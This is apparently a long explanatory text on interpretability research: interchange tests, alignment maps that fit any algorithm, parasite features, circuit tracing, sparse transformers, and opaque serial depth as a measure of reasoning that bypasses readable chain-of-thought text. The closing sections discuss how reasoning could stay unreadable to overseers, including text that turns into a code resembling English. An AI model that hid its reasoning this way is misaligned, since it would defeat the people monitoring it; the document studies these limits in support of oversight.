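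The example also reveals a weakness in interchange tests. Suppose we treat D1 and D2 as a hidden state and use an alignment map that re-expresses them as B1 and B2. We copy B1 from another input, convert back to D1 and D2, and let the circuit finish. The output always matches that of the two-stage algorithm. But to convert back, the map must compute D2 by checking whether the new B1 equals the old B2, which is the last step of the two-stage algorithm. The map therefore performs that step, and the circuit only copies the result.

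### Two algorithms with perfect scores

Linear alignment maps can't produce this particular match, because checking whether two values are equal is not a linear operation. But they don't guarantee a unique account either. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) report in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that Méloux and colleagues showed, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it.

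The previous section's two procedures for adding three numbers can both fit one network. Suppose the network's hidden state is a copy of the inputs, and its last layer adds all three at once. We can then find a linear alignment map for each procedure. The table shows what happens when we copy the intermediate sum from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5).

| Sum that the algorithm computes first | New variables | Value copied | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
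|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | x1 + x2, x2, x3 | 9 | (6, 3, 5) | 14 |
| x2 + x3 | x1, x2, x2 + x3 | 11 | (1, 3, 8) | 12 |

Both outputs match what the corresponding algorithm predicts, and the same holds for every pair of inputs. A suitable rotation would work just as well. The two accounts are compatible as claims about interventions. They conflict only if we take them to describe the order in which the network adds the numbers, and both are false as descriptions of that order.

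In other cases, several algorithms match the same network without conflicting. In the alignment search on the equality task, an algorithm that stores only the first comparison fitted about as well as one that stores both. The two are compatible because the first algorithm only leaves out a detail.

### Why unrestricted maps fit everything

With no limit on the alignment map, matching becomes almost automatic. The main theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

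- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in a suitable order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
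- The network gives the right answer for every input.

The conditions are fairly mild. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second condition if we ignore rounding. The last condition requires that the network and the algorithm already agree on ordinary inputs.

The proof goes through the layers in order and uses the fact that there are far more real numbers than inputs. Only countably many hidden states can arise at a layer, even if we include those that result from interchanges at earlier layers. We can therefore choose an alignment map that gives each of these states a different value on every new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state, and therefore the input, so we can look up the value that any variable of the algorithm should have.

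An interchange combines serial numbers from different runs, and the algorithm determines what the answer should be for each new combination. The third condition ensures that some hidden state leads the network to that answer, and uncountably many do. We define the inverse map to send each combination to one of these states that is not already in use. Because there are only countably many combinations, an unused state is always available and the map remains invertible. The spare coordinate preserves the information that later layers need.

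The network now gives the predicted answer after every interchange, because we have built the predictions into the map. If the algorithm gives "yes", the map supplies a state that makes the network output "yes". The alignment map that fitted the second circuit to the two-stage algorithm did the same on a small scale.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. So Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, the most flexible of which were invertible neural networks.

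The first experiments used small networks trained on the equality-of-pairs task. With linear maps, the scores for the algorithms that store comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original work on alignment search. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent loss of the comparisons after the early layers therefore depends on using linear maps.

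The best of five attempts with randomly weighted networks scored over 80%, although these networks had learned nothing about the task. An algorithm that stores the first object never scored much above 50% with any map. Further tests suggested that the network's states contained the object but that the map wasn't flexible enough to use it.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name task from the GPT-2 experiments. The algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Only the two largest sizes learned the task, yet the non-linear map reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. For the two smallest sizes, the score was lower after full training.

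These random models don't solve the task, so they violate the theorem's last condition, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the experiment's result. A perfect score on a model that can't do the task is not evidence of how the model does it. Training adjusts the map so that the model produces the algorithm's answers, and a sufficiently flexible map can learn to do this with almost any model.

### An older argument about stones and computers

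Philosophers worried about this kind of triviality long before alignment maps. On an early view of computation, a physical system implements a program if we can map its states to the program's states so that the transitions match. Suppose a stone warms up during the morning. We could label its successive temperatures with the successive states of a program that adds 6 and 8, and the stone would count as having added them. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) used similar arguments against theories that set weak conditions for implementation.

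David Chalmers replied in 1996 with a stricter condition. We must be able to divide the system into suitable parts whose causal relations mirror the structure of the computation. This rules out the labelled stone, because its states have no separate parts and its labels don't tell us what would have happened with other numbers. Geiger and colleagues build on this idea, using causal abstraction to specify what mirroring requires.

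The theorem shows that requiring parts and counterfactuals does not rule out trivial accounts if we can choose the parts freely. Each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinate, and the network responds correctly to every interchange. This is less extreme than the case of the stone, because only the claim about the intermediate steps becomes trivial. The meanings of the inputs and outputs are still fixed in advance, the network has to give the right answers, and the interventions use only values that arise from actual inputs.

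### Restricting the map or demanding predictions

One response is to allow only linear alignment maps. This restriction is reasonable because a layer usually begins by forming weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use a variable that is available as a weighted sum. Geiger and colleagues list successful uses of linear maps in arithmetic, factual recall, game playing and several other tasks. As of 2025, they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that had turned out to need a non-linear map.

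Some smaller networks are exceptions. Csordás and others found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols stored each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude. No rotation separates the two, so we would miss such variables if we ruled out all non-linear maps.

The Pythia results give linear maps some support. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the name task, the linear score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to take this as support for linear representations but can't justify the inference formally. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task. The comparison also doesn't establish how complex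 a map can be before its score becomes uninformative, a question researchers debated about probes and never settled.

Another response is to require the match to predict new cases, which Geiger and colleagues regard as the most useful way to approach these questions. The result depends on what counts as new. In the Pythia experiments, the maps did well on test sentences that were not in the training data, but scored low when the test sentences shared no names with the training sentences. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to change who the giver is.

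This is a better test than a high score on familiar material, but it has limits. The theorem's map covers every possible input, so in principle a perfect map for new names also exists. The test shows only whether a map fitted to a limited sample works beyond that sample. If the map works, either the network treats the new cases like the old ones or the map has learned a shortcut that applies to both. If the map fails, one trained on more varied examples might still succeed.

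### Directions that never vary

Linear maps have a different weakness, which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called an interpretability illusion in 2024. A hidden state may contain one direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that would affect the output if it changed but stays constant in ordinary runs. An intervention that combines the two can then change the output.

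Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, u and v, and the later layers ignore u and add v to the score for "yes". Rotating the state by 45 degrees gives the variables z1 = 0.71(u + v) and z2 = 0.71(u − v). The table shows the result of copying z1 in two networks.

| What v does in ordinary runs | Base (u, v) | Source (u, v) | Base after copying z1 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
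| Stays at 0 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Changes together with u | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | +2 |

In the first network, the two inputs normally get the same score. The intervention creates a difference by giving v a value that no input produces, so the score for z1 suggests a cause that plays no part in ordinary runs.

In a reply to Makelov's group, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that using an ignored direction is not a fault in itself. The second network, for example, represents the feature by changing u and v together, although its later layers ignore the change in u. Copying z1 moves the base state exactly to the source state, as a real change of input would. The intervention therefore follows the network's normal route, even though half of the movement has no effect on the output.

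This seems right, so we can't dismiss a match just because it involves directions that don't affect later layers. We need to know whether the part that changes the output also varies with the feature in ordinary runs.

### Joining two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a parasite feature as a false variable that an alignment map creates by joining a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The map can mislead us in this way even if both directions are active.

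One thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, then adds a neuron that equals −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Gender doesn't determine whether the verb is singular or plural, but a linear map can make it look as if gender does.

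Let u be the new neuron, and let v be the direction that controls the verb, with negative values favouring "is" and positive ones "are". For simplicity, suppose v is −1 for every singular subject. Then "the man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). We use the map

- z1 = u
- z2 = v − u

For "the man", z1 is −1 and z2 is 0. If we copy z1 = 1 from "the woman" and convert back, u becomes 1 and v becomes z1 + z2 = 1. The model now favours "are". The new neuron still has no effect on anything, but the map uses its value to calculate how far to move v.

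The general formula shows how this works. Copying one coordinate under a linear map gives

new state = base state + [r · (source state − base state)] w,

where r is the direction in which the map measures the difference between the inputs and w is the direction in which it moves the base state. Here r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). With a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, and the 45-degree rotation in the previous example would raise v only from −1 to 0. More general linear maps can measure in one direction and push much harder in another.

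Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists if the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups along one direction and another direction steers the output. The groups must be tight because the map also amplifies differences within each group, which could otherwise change the answer. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so requiring the map to be a rotation reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

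The proof for linear maps also requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs, a condition the theorem doesn't list. They must agree because copying a state from an input into itself changes nothing. The invented gender rule fails this condition because it gives "are" after "the woman", while the model outputs "is". The rule can still pass a test that measures only how far an intervention shifts the output.

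### Parasites in verb agreement and addition

To find parasite features in real models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the whole hidden state and then apply an invertible linear map to just two of the rotated numbers.

The first case study applied the invented gender rule to Pythia-1B, with no added neuron and only singular subjects. The trained map could use the subject's gender to shift the model's preference between singular and plural verbs on new sentences, most effectively at layer 4. Rotations also had some effect, but less consistently.

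The researchers then moved hidden states to points across the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. Masculine and feminine subjects separated along one diagonal, while the preference for singular or plural verbs changed along the other. For comparison, they trained a map on genuine subject-verb agreement. With that map, singular subjects lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region that produced plural verbs. The right angle between the diagonals is weak evidence by itself, because a linear map can change angles. The stronger evidence is that gender made no difference to which output region an ordinary sentence fell in.

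The second case study is more worrying, because a researcher might easily believe the result. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4 to get 11, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A published benchmark for interpretability methods proposed that language models also use a carry variable. If Llama-3.1-8B uses one, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81.

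The model answers over 99% of such sums correctly. The benchmark's rotations had failed to find the carry variable, but the more flexible maps produced the predicted changes with high accuracy, especially at layer 20. By the usual standard, this result would count as finding the variable.

Two further tests undermine that conclusion. Removing the two-dimensional part of the hidden state that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. The researchers acknowledge that later layers might have compensated for the loss, so this test alone doesn't prove that the model doesn't use that part.

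The other, stronger test used new maps trained to raise or lower the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, based on the same carry information. Each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. A carry should change the answer by 10, and no sensible account of addition has a carry that changes it by 3. Since the method finds all these variables equally easily, its success with 10 is not good evidence for a real carry variable. The model might still have one that a linear map can't isolate.

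A similar test with sentiment shows that the problem isn't limited to arithmetic. In sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", the adjectives should determine whether the model judges the sentiment positive or negative. A map trained on Llama-3.1-8B instead linked the judgement to whether the noun referred to food or entertainment. On sentences whose nouns and adjectives had not appeared in training, copying the noun's category made the intended judgement 37 times as likely relative to the other one, so this false account passed a modest test of prediction.

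The definition given by Sutter, Yao and colleagues requires the two directions to be causally unrelated, which they admit is hard to define precisely. We know from grammar whether the requirement is met in the gender example, but we have no such knowledge for a carry variable. It is therefore a useful control to try the same method on deliberately absurd alternatives, such as a carry worth 3.

### Which changes of variables preserve an account

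*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out which changes of variables are harmless. It considers representations in which each concept is encoded by a block, or group of coordinates. Some training methods provably recover such blocks under certain assumptions but leave the coordinates inside each one undetermined, a property called block identifiability. Two training runs can then give the same block quite different coordinates, and it isn't obvious that an intervention means the same thing in both.

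The theorem allows any invertible change within a block, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, as long as we track where each block goes. These changes preserve every causal account that assigns one concept to each block. Any other invertible change breaks at least one such account.

In the equality-of-pairs network, h1 and h2 form the block for the first comparison, and h3 and h4 form the block for the second. The guarantee still applies if we replace h1 and h2 with their sum and difference, because the change stays within one block. Replacing h1 with h1 + h3 mixes the blocks, so the guarantee no longer applies.

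Zaghw and colleagues use two binary variables, X1 and X2, to show what can go wrong. Let Y1 record whether X1 differs from X2, and let Y2 equal X2. Setting X1 to 0 then means copying the current value of Y2 into Y1, rather than setting a variable to a fixed value. Finding X1 requires both Y1 and Y2. The second circuit of Geiger and colleagues involves the same kind of mixing, because recovering B2 requires both D1 and D2.

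A particular account may still hold after a change that mixes blocks. Suppose the first concept is whether X1 differs from X2, and X3 belongs to another block. If we flip both X1 and X2 whenever X3 is 1, the concept keeps its value because the two flips cancel out. The theorem guarantees only that some other account built on the same blocks will fail.

The result shows how to translate a causal account from one representation to another, assuming the account is correct. We can't use it to choose between two competing accounts or to determine whether a variable is a parasite.

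It does suggest a way to check whether two networks share an account. We can fit a separate invertible map between each pair of corresponding blocks, use these maps to transfer an intervention from one network to the other, and see whether it has the intended effect. In a small experiment on synthetic data, Zaghw and colleagues found that the effects were approximately preserved between independently trained autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. With two language models, a researcher would first have to find the blocks, and an alignment search could join unrelated directions in either model.

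## What limits do opaque learned steps set?

A learned step can stay opaque, with no known description shorter than its weights, even when researchers have full access to the network. Opacity doesn't cast doubt on an effect measured on a particular input, but it makes it hard to explain that effect or predict what the step will do on untested inputs.

### What remains unknown when every number is available

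The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in 2009, in work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its relevant elements. Opacity therefore depends on what the person knows. The two-input comparison network is transparent to anyone who has read its formulas. Reading the 1.6 trillion weights of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model at one per second would take about 50,000 years, so that model is opaque to everyone, even someone who has all the weights on disk.

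Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three things a person might know about a computer system. The last column of the table applies her distinction to a trained network.

| Kind of transparency | What the person knows | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The algorithm that the whole system follows | Usually missing |
| Structural | How the code carries out the algorithm | The code is available, but it mostly says how to multiply tables of weights |
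| Run | What happened in one run, on particular hardware and data | Largely available, because researchers can record every hidden state |

In one sense we know the algorithm of a trained network, which is to multiply and add these particular numbers in this order. But we lack a shorter account that a person could follow and use.

Some learned steps may have no shorter account. A function that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 20 yes/no inputs has to fix 2^20, or 1,048,576, answers, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 descriptions of at most a million bits, so almost none of these functions have a description even 5% shorter than the full list of answers. Training doesn't pick functions at random, and training on regular tasks probably tends to produce functions with shorter descriptions, but nothing guarantees that a learned step has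 a description short enough to understand.

### A chip that researchers could measure completely

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much an investigator can learn from complete access to a system. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, down to its individual transistors. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's "behaviours", then analysed it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

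In one experiment they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Some removals had no effect, some stopped every game, and some stopped only one. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong helps with some general operation, such as adding two numbers, that happens to matter to one game in the test. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because the chip has no part for Donkey Kong.

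Each removal still supported the true causal claim that the game would not have started without that transistor. The mistake is to infer from this what the transistor is for. Recording more data wouldn't have corrected that mistake, because the experimenters already had all the data there was.

The comparison with neural networks has limits. Engineers designed the chip in separate units and can describe it briefly in terms of registers, adders and instructions, but a learned step may have no short description. On the other hand, Jonas and Kording mostly used general-purpose methods of data analysis. The interchange tests for causal abstraction start from a proposed algorithm and check its predictions, which is a better way to find an adder if someone has thought to look for one.

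### What opacity blocks and what it leaves intact

Suppose researchers ablate an opaque layer on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a collection, and 300 answers change. Without knowing what the layer does, they can tell that each of those 300 answers depended on the layer's normal output in the way they tested, and they can estimate that the same ablation would change about 27% to 33% of answers in the whole collection.

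The estimate doesn't extend to a different collection of prompts, though. Researchers can rerun the experiment on a new prompt, but they can't test every prompt in advance, and a user may send one unlike any they tried. If they knew that the layer counts brackets, they could work out which new prompts should cause trouble.

Opacity also makes it unclear which variables a good explanation would use. Ryan Nefdt (2020) raises a version of this problem in *A Puzzle Concerning Compositionality in Machines*. A language is compositional if the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how the phrase combines them. Networks handle new sentences well, so they might work compositionally too. Opacity makes this hard to check because it hides which parts of a network carry meanings.

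Neurons are the obvious variables to use in a causal explanation of a network, but many of them respond to a mixture of unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. We can choose other variables, but several incompatible choices may fit the same network.

### Replacing neurons with concepts

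The main remedy is to replace opaque steps with ones that people can understand. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) present an early version in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They accept that a causal model with one variable per neuron is technically correct, but say it explains poorly. A user may want to know whether the network identified a pedestrian because it detected a head. An experiment on a single neuron can't answer that question if no neuron represents heads.

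Harradon and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders at three or four layers of an image network. Each autoencoder compressed the layer's output into a few simple image-like maps and then reconstructed the output from them. The training rewarded smooth, sparse maps and put much more weight on preserving the network's final classification than on reproducing the layer's exact numbers. Harradon and colleagues then used the maps as the concepts in a causal model and intervened on them to estimate their effects.

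They say the concept model should ideally match the neuron model in its distribution of inputs and outputs, and in the effects of changing the input. These requirements are too weak to support claims about intermediate steps, because a model with no hidden variables can reproduce every effect of changing the input, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues' corollary shows. To support a claim that the network relies on a concept, the two models must also agree on the effects of changing the concept itself.

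### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same remedy to language models on a much larger scale. They trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the original model's feedforward parts. It has far more units than the original has neurons, but only about a hundred are active at each token position. Many of these units, called features, respond to something a person can name.

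The features at layer l read the hidden state h_l, and their activations are

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l h_l),

where E_l is a learned table of weights and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to 0. The imitation of the feedforward output at layer l is

D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + ... + D_(l→l) a_l.

Each D is another learned table. A feature at layer 3 can therefore contribute to the imitated outputs of layer 3 and all later layers, which is why the design is called a cross-layer transcoder. Training penalises imitation errors and the use of many active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

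A replacement model is the original model with its feedforward parts swapped for the transcoder. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was fairly demanding, because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, this level of agreement makes the replacement a poor guide to any particular decision by the original.

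Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate, local replacement model for each prompt. As Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains, the local version adds the transcoder's error back so that each layer's output, and therefore the final output, exactly matches the original model's. It also fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt.

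This match is little evidence that the two will agree on other inputs. Suppose a feedforward part computes x², and the transcoder imitates it with 2x. On the input 3, the original gives 9 and the imitation gives 6, so the error term is 3. The local replacement is 2x + 3, which also gives 9. If we change x to 2, the original gives 4 but the local replacement gives 7, because the error term stays at 3.

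### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model reaches its output. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the scores of possible next tokens. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection. If features with activations of 2 and 3 feed a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.1, they contribute 1.0 and −0.3. Adding up all the contributions gives the third feature's value before its threshold.

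A full graph can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so people group similar features by hand to make sense of the graph.

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote the word's first letter, then to features that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention. The method doesn't explain this, because the graph includes the information that attention moves but not why attention moves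 it.

The error terms also leave a gap, since they have no incoming arrows to explain what they contribute to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps.

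### Does a claim about the replacement hold for the original?

Ameisen and colleagues warn that a local replacement can match the original's output without using the same mechanism. A small example shows how badly the two can differ even when the transcoder makes no errors. Suppose three inputs are each 0 or 1, and the original network works in two steps:

- layer 1 computes b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 1
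- layer 2 computes c = ReLU(b + x3 − 1), which is 1 only if b and x3 are both 1

A cross-layer transcoder could imitate both layers with two features that read only the inputs:

- F = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), which adds its value to both b and c
- G = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1), which adds its value to b only

On all eight inputs, this gives the right values of b and c. But F produces c without using b. The table shows what happens when we overwrite b.

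| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Change | c in the original | c in the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | none | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | set b to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | none | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | set b to 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the original, b causes c, but in the replacement it doesn't, and a graph of the replacement would show a single step from the inputs to c. Training could favour this replacement, because a faithful imitation of (1, 1, 1) needs two active features, one for each layer, whereas the shortcut needs only F. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use is smaller for one feature that writes equally to two layers than for two features that write to one layer each.

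An intervention on b in the original would expose the problem. Ameisen and colleagues ran this kind of check by changing the original model's hidden states in the direction of a feature and comparing the results with the graph. They found general qualitative agreement, with some deviations. In the companion paper's best-known case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the graph shows features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

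A causal claim about the replacement therefore doesn't automatically hold for the original network. Evidence that the original uses a step found in the graph has to come from intervening on the original. The results can still mislead if the intervention creates unnatural states or if other components compensate for it. Until a step has been tested this way, claims about it apply only to the replacement.

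### Training a network to be readable

Another remedy is to train a network whose own steps are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

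The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do the task while everything else stayed fixed at its average value, a method called mean ablation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were both necessary and sufficient, at least under this kind of ablation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is not a perfect test.

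One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first feedforward part, one neuron is positive for any opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing quote.

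The parts involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to close only one bracket by mistake.

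Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and found it in the complete model. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets. An ablation on the original test inputs would show that the averaging head matters, but not that it fails on long lists. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they too use something like an average, although they could fail for another reason.

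Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable systems. They chose the three circuits they examined by hand because the circuits seemed simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other things. Gao and colleagues also mention the pessimistic possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

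A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

To learn about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned translations between their hidden states at each layer. They changed the signal for the type of quote in a four-layer sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A second experiment, about when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The translated change can therefore control the dense model's output, but this doesn't show that the dense model computes the signal in the same way, so claims about how the sparse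 model works may not hold for the dense one.

### Counting the steps between readable points

People may not need to understand every layer if a model regularly produces text they can read. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token they write becomes input for the next run of the layers, so a long calculation has to pass through text at many points.

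Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much calculation fits between readable values. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a readable value. They count simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, or applying a function like ReLU to one number. Operations that can run at the same time count once. Layers would be too vague a unit, because it is unclear whether normalisation, for instance, is a layer of its own.

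Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by the weights (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a total of 2.
- The second layer multiplies (1 step), adds four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds four products (2 steps), for a total of 3.

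The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound because the formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and a shallower one might exist. The size limit matters because a huge table of answers could otherwise replace almost any long calculation with a short one.

If every input and output token counts as readable, an ordinary transformer's opaque depth is that of a single run through its layers. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Longer texts barely raise these bounds. Doubling the length adds 8 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model, because adding twice as many numbers in pairs takes one more round. If a model instead passed its last hidden state back to its first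 layer 1,000 times without writing anything readable, its opaque depth would be about 1,000 times as large.

### One model with two very different depths

DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that mixes the representations of all possible tokens according to their probabilities. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Gemma 4, the model it is based on, and the result depends heavily on what counts as readable.

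| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure is the depth if the model makes all 48 revisions. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which makes the depth about a third as large.

Engels and colleagues argue that the states are largely readable. They restricted each mixture to tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the first revisions, over 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one. This is good evidence that the states mostly hold guesses about the text. It isn't conclusive, because the remaining tokens kept their exact probabilities, which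 could carry information beyond the tokens themselves.

The process can also be unclear even when the states are readable. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which means understanding the states, from algorithmic transparency, which means understanding how the model gets from one state to the next. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was a cause of the later numbers but does not appear in the finished answer.

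### A rule for what counts as readable

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed rule for readable points, so that developers can calculate the measure before they train a model. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
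- It still outputs only tokens that got their meaning from that training.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

Under the rule, DiffusionGemma has high opaque depth because the mixtures it passes on are not ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues know of evidence that researchers can often decode these mixtures, but they expect decoding to work less well in larger models.

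Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. These systems turn a hidden state into a written description and then try to reconstruct the state from the words. Sheffield and colleagues also object to counting these descriptions as readable points if a model uses them to pass on its own states. Training would reward any text from which the state can be recovered, so the words could become an arbitrary code that still looks like English.

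The rule counts an ordinary chain of thought as readable even if further training garbles it, because the rule classifies text by where its tokens came from. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback in exchange for a measure that developers can apply in advance. They recommend testing separately how informative the text is, and want developers to report the depth to complement those tests.

The numbers also depend on the counting method. Sheffield and colleagues treat any function of two 32-bit values as one operation and get an upper bound of 1,954 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, less than half the earlier figure. Developers who keep their designs secret should therefore report their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method to measure both.

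Another problem arises with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in which each of the 61 layers twice runs a repeated normalisation that takes 100 steps. This adds 12,200 steps in total, but each routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't hide any sophisticated reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting high score a flaw in their definition.

### Possible steps and actual steps

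Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on how long a chain of unread calculation can be, but it doesn't measure how much of that length a model uses. Experiments on trained language models suggest that many later layers build little on one another, so the actual chains may be much shorter than the bound.

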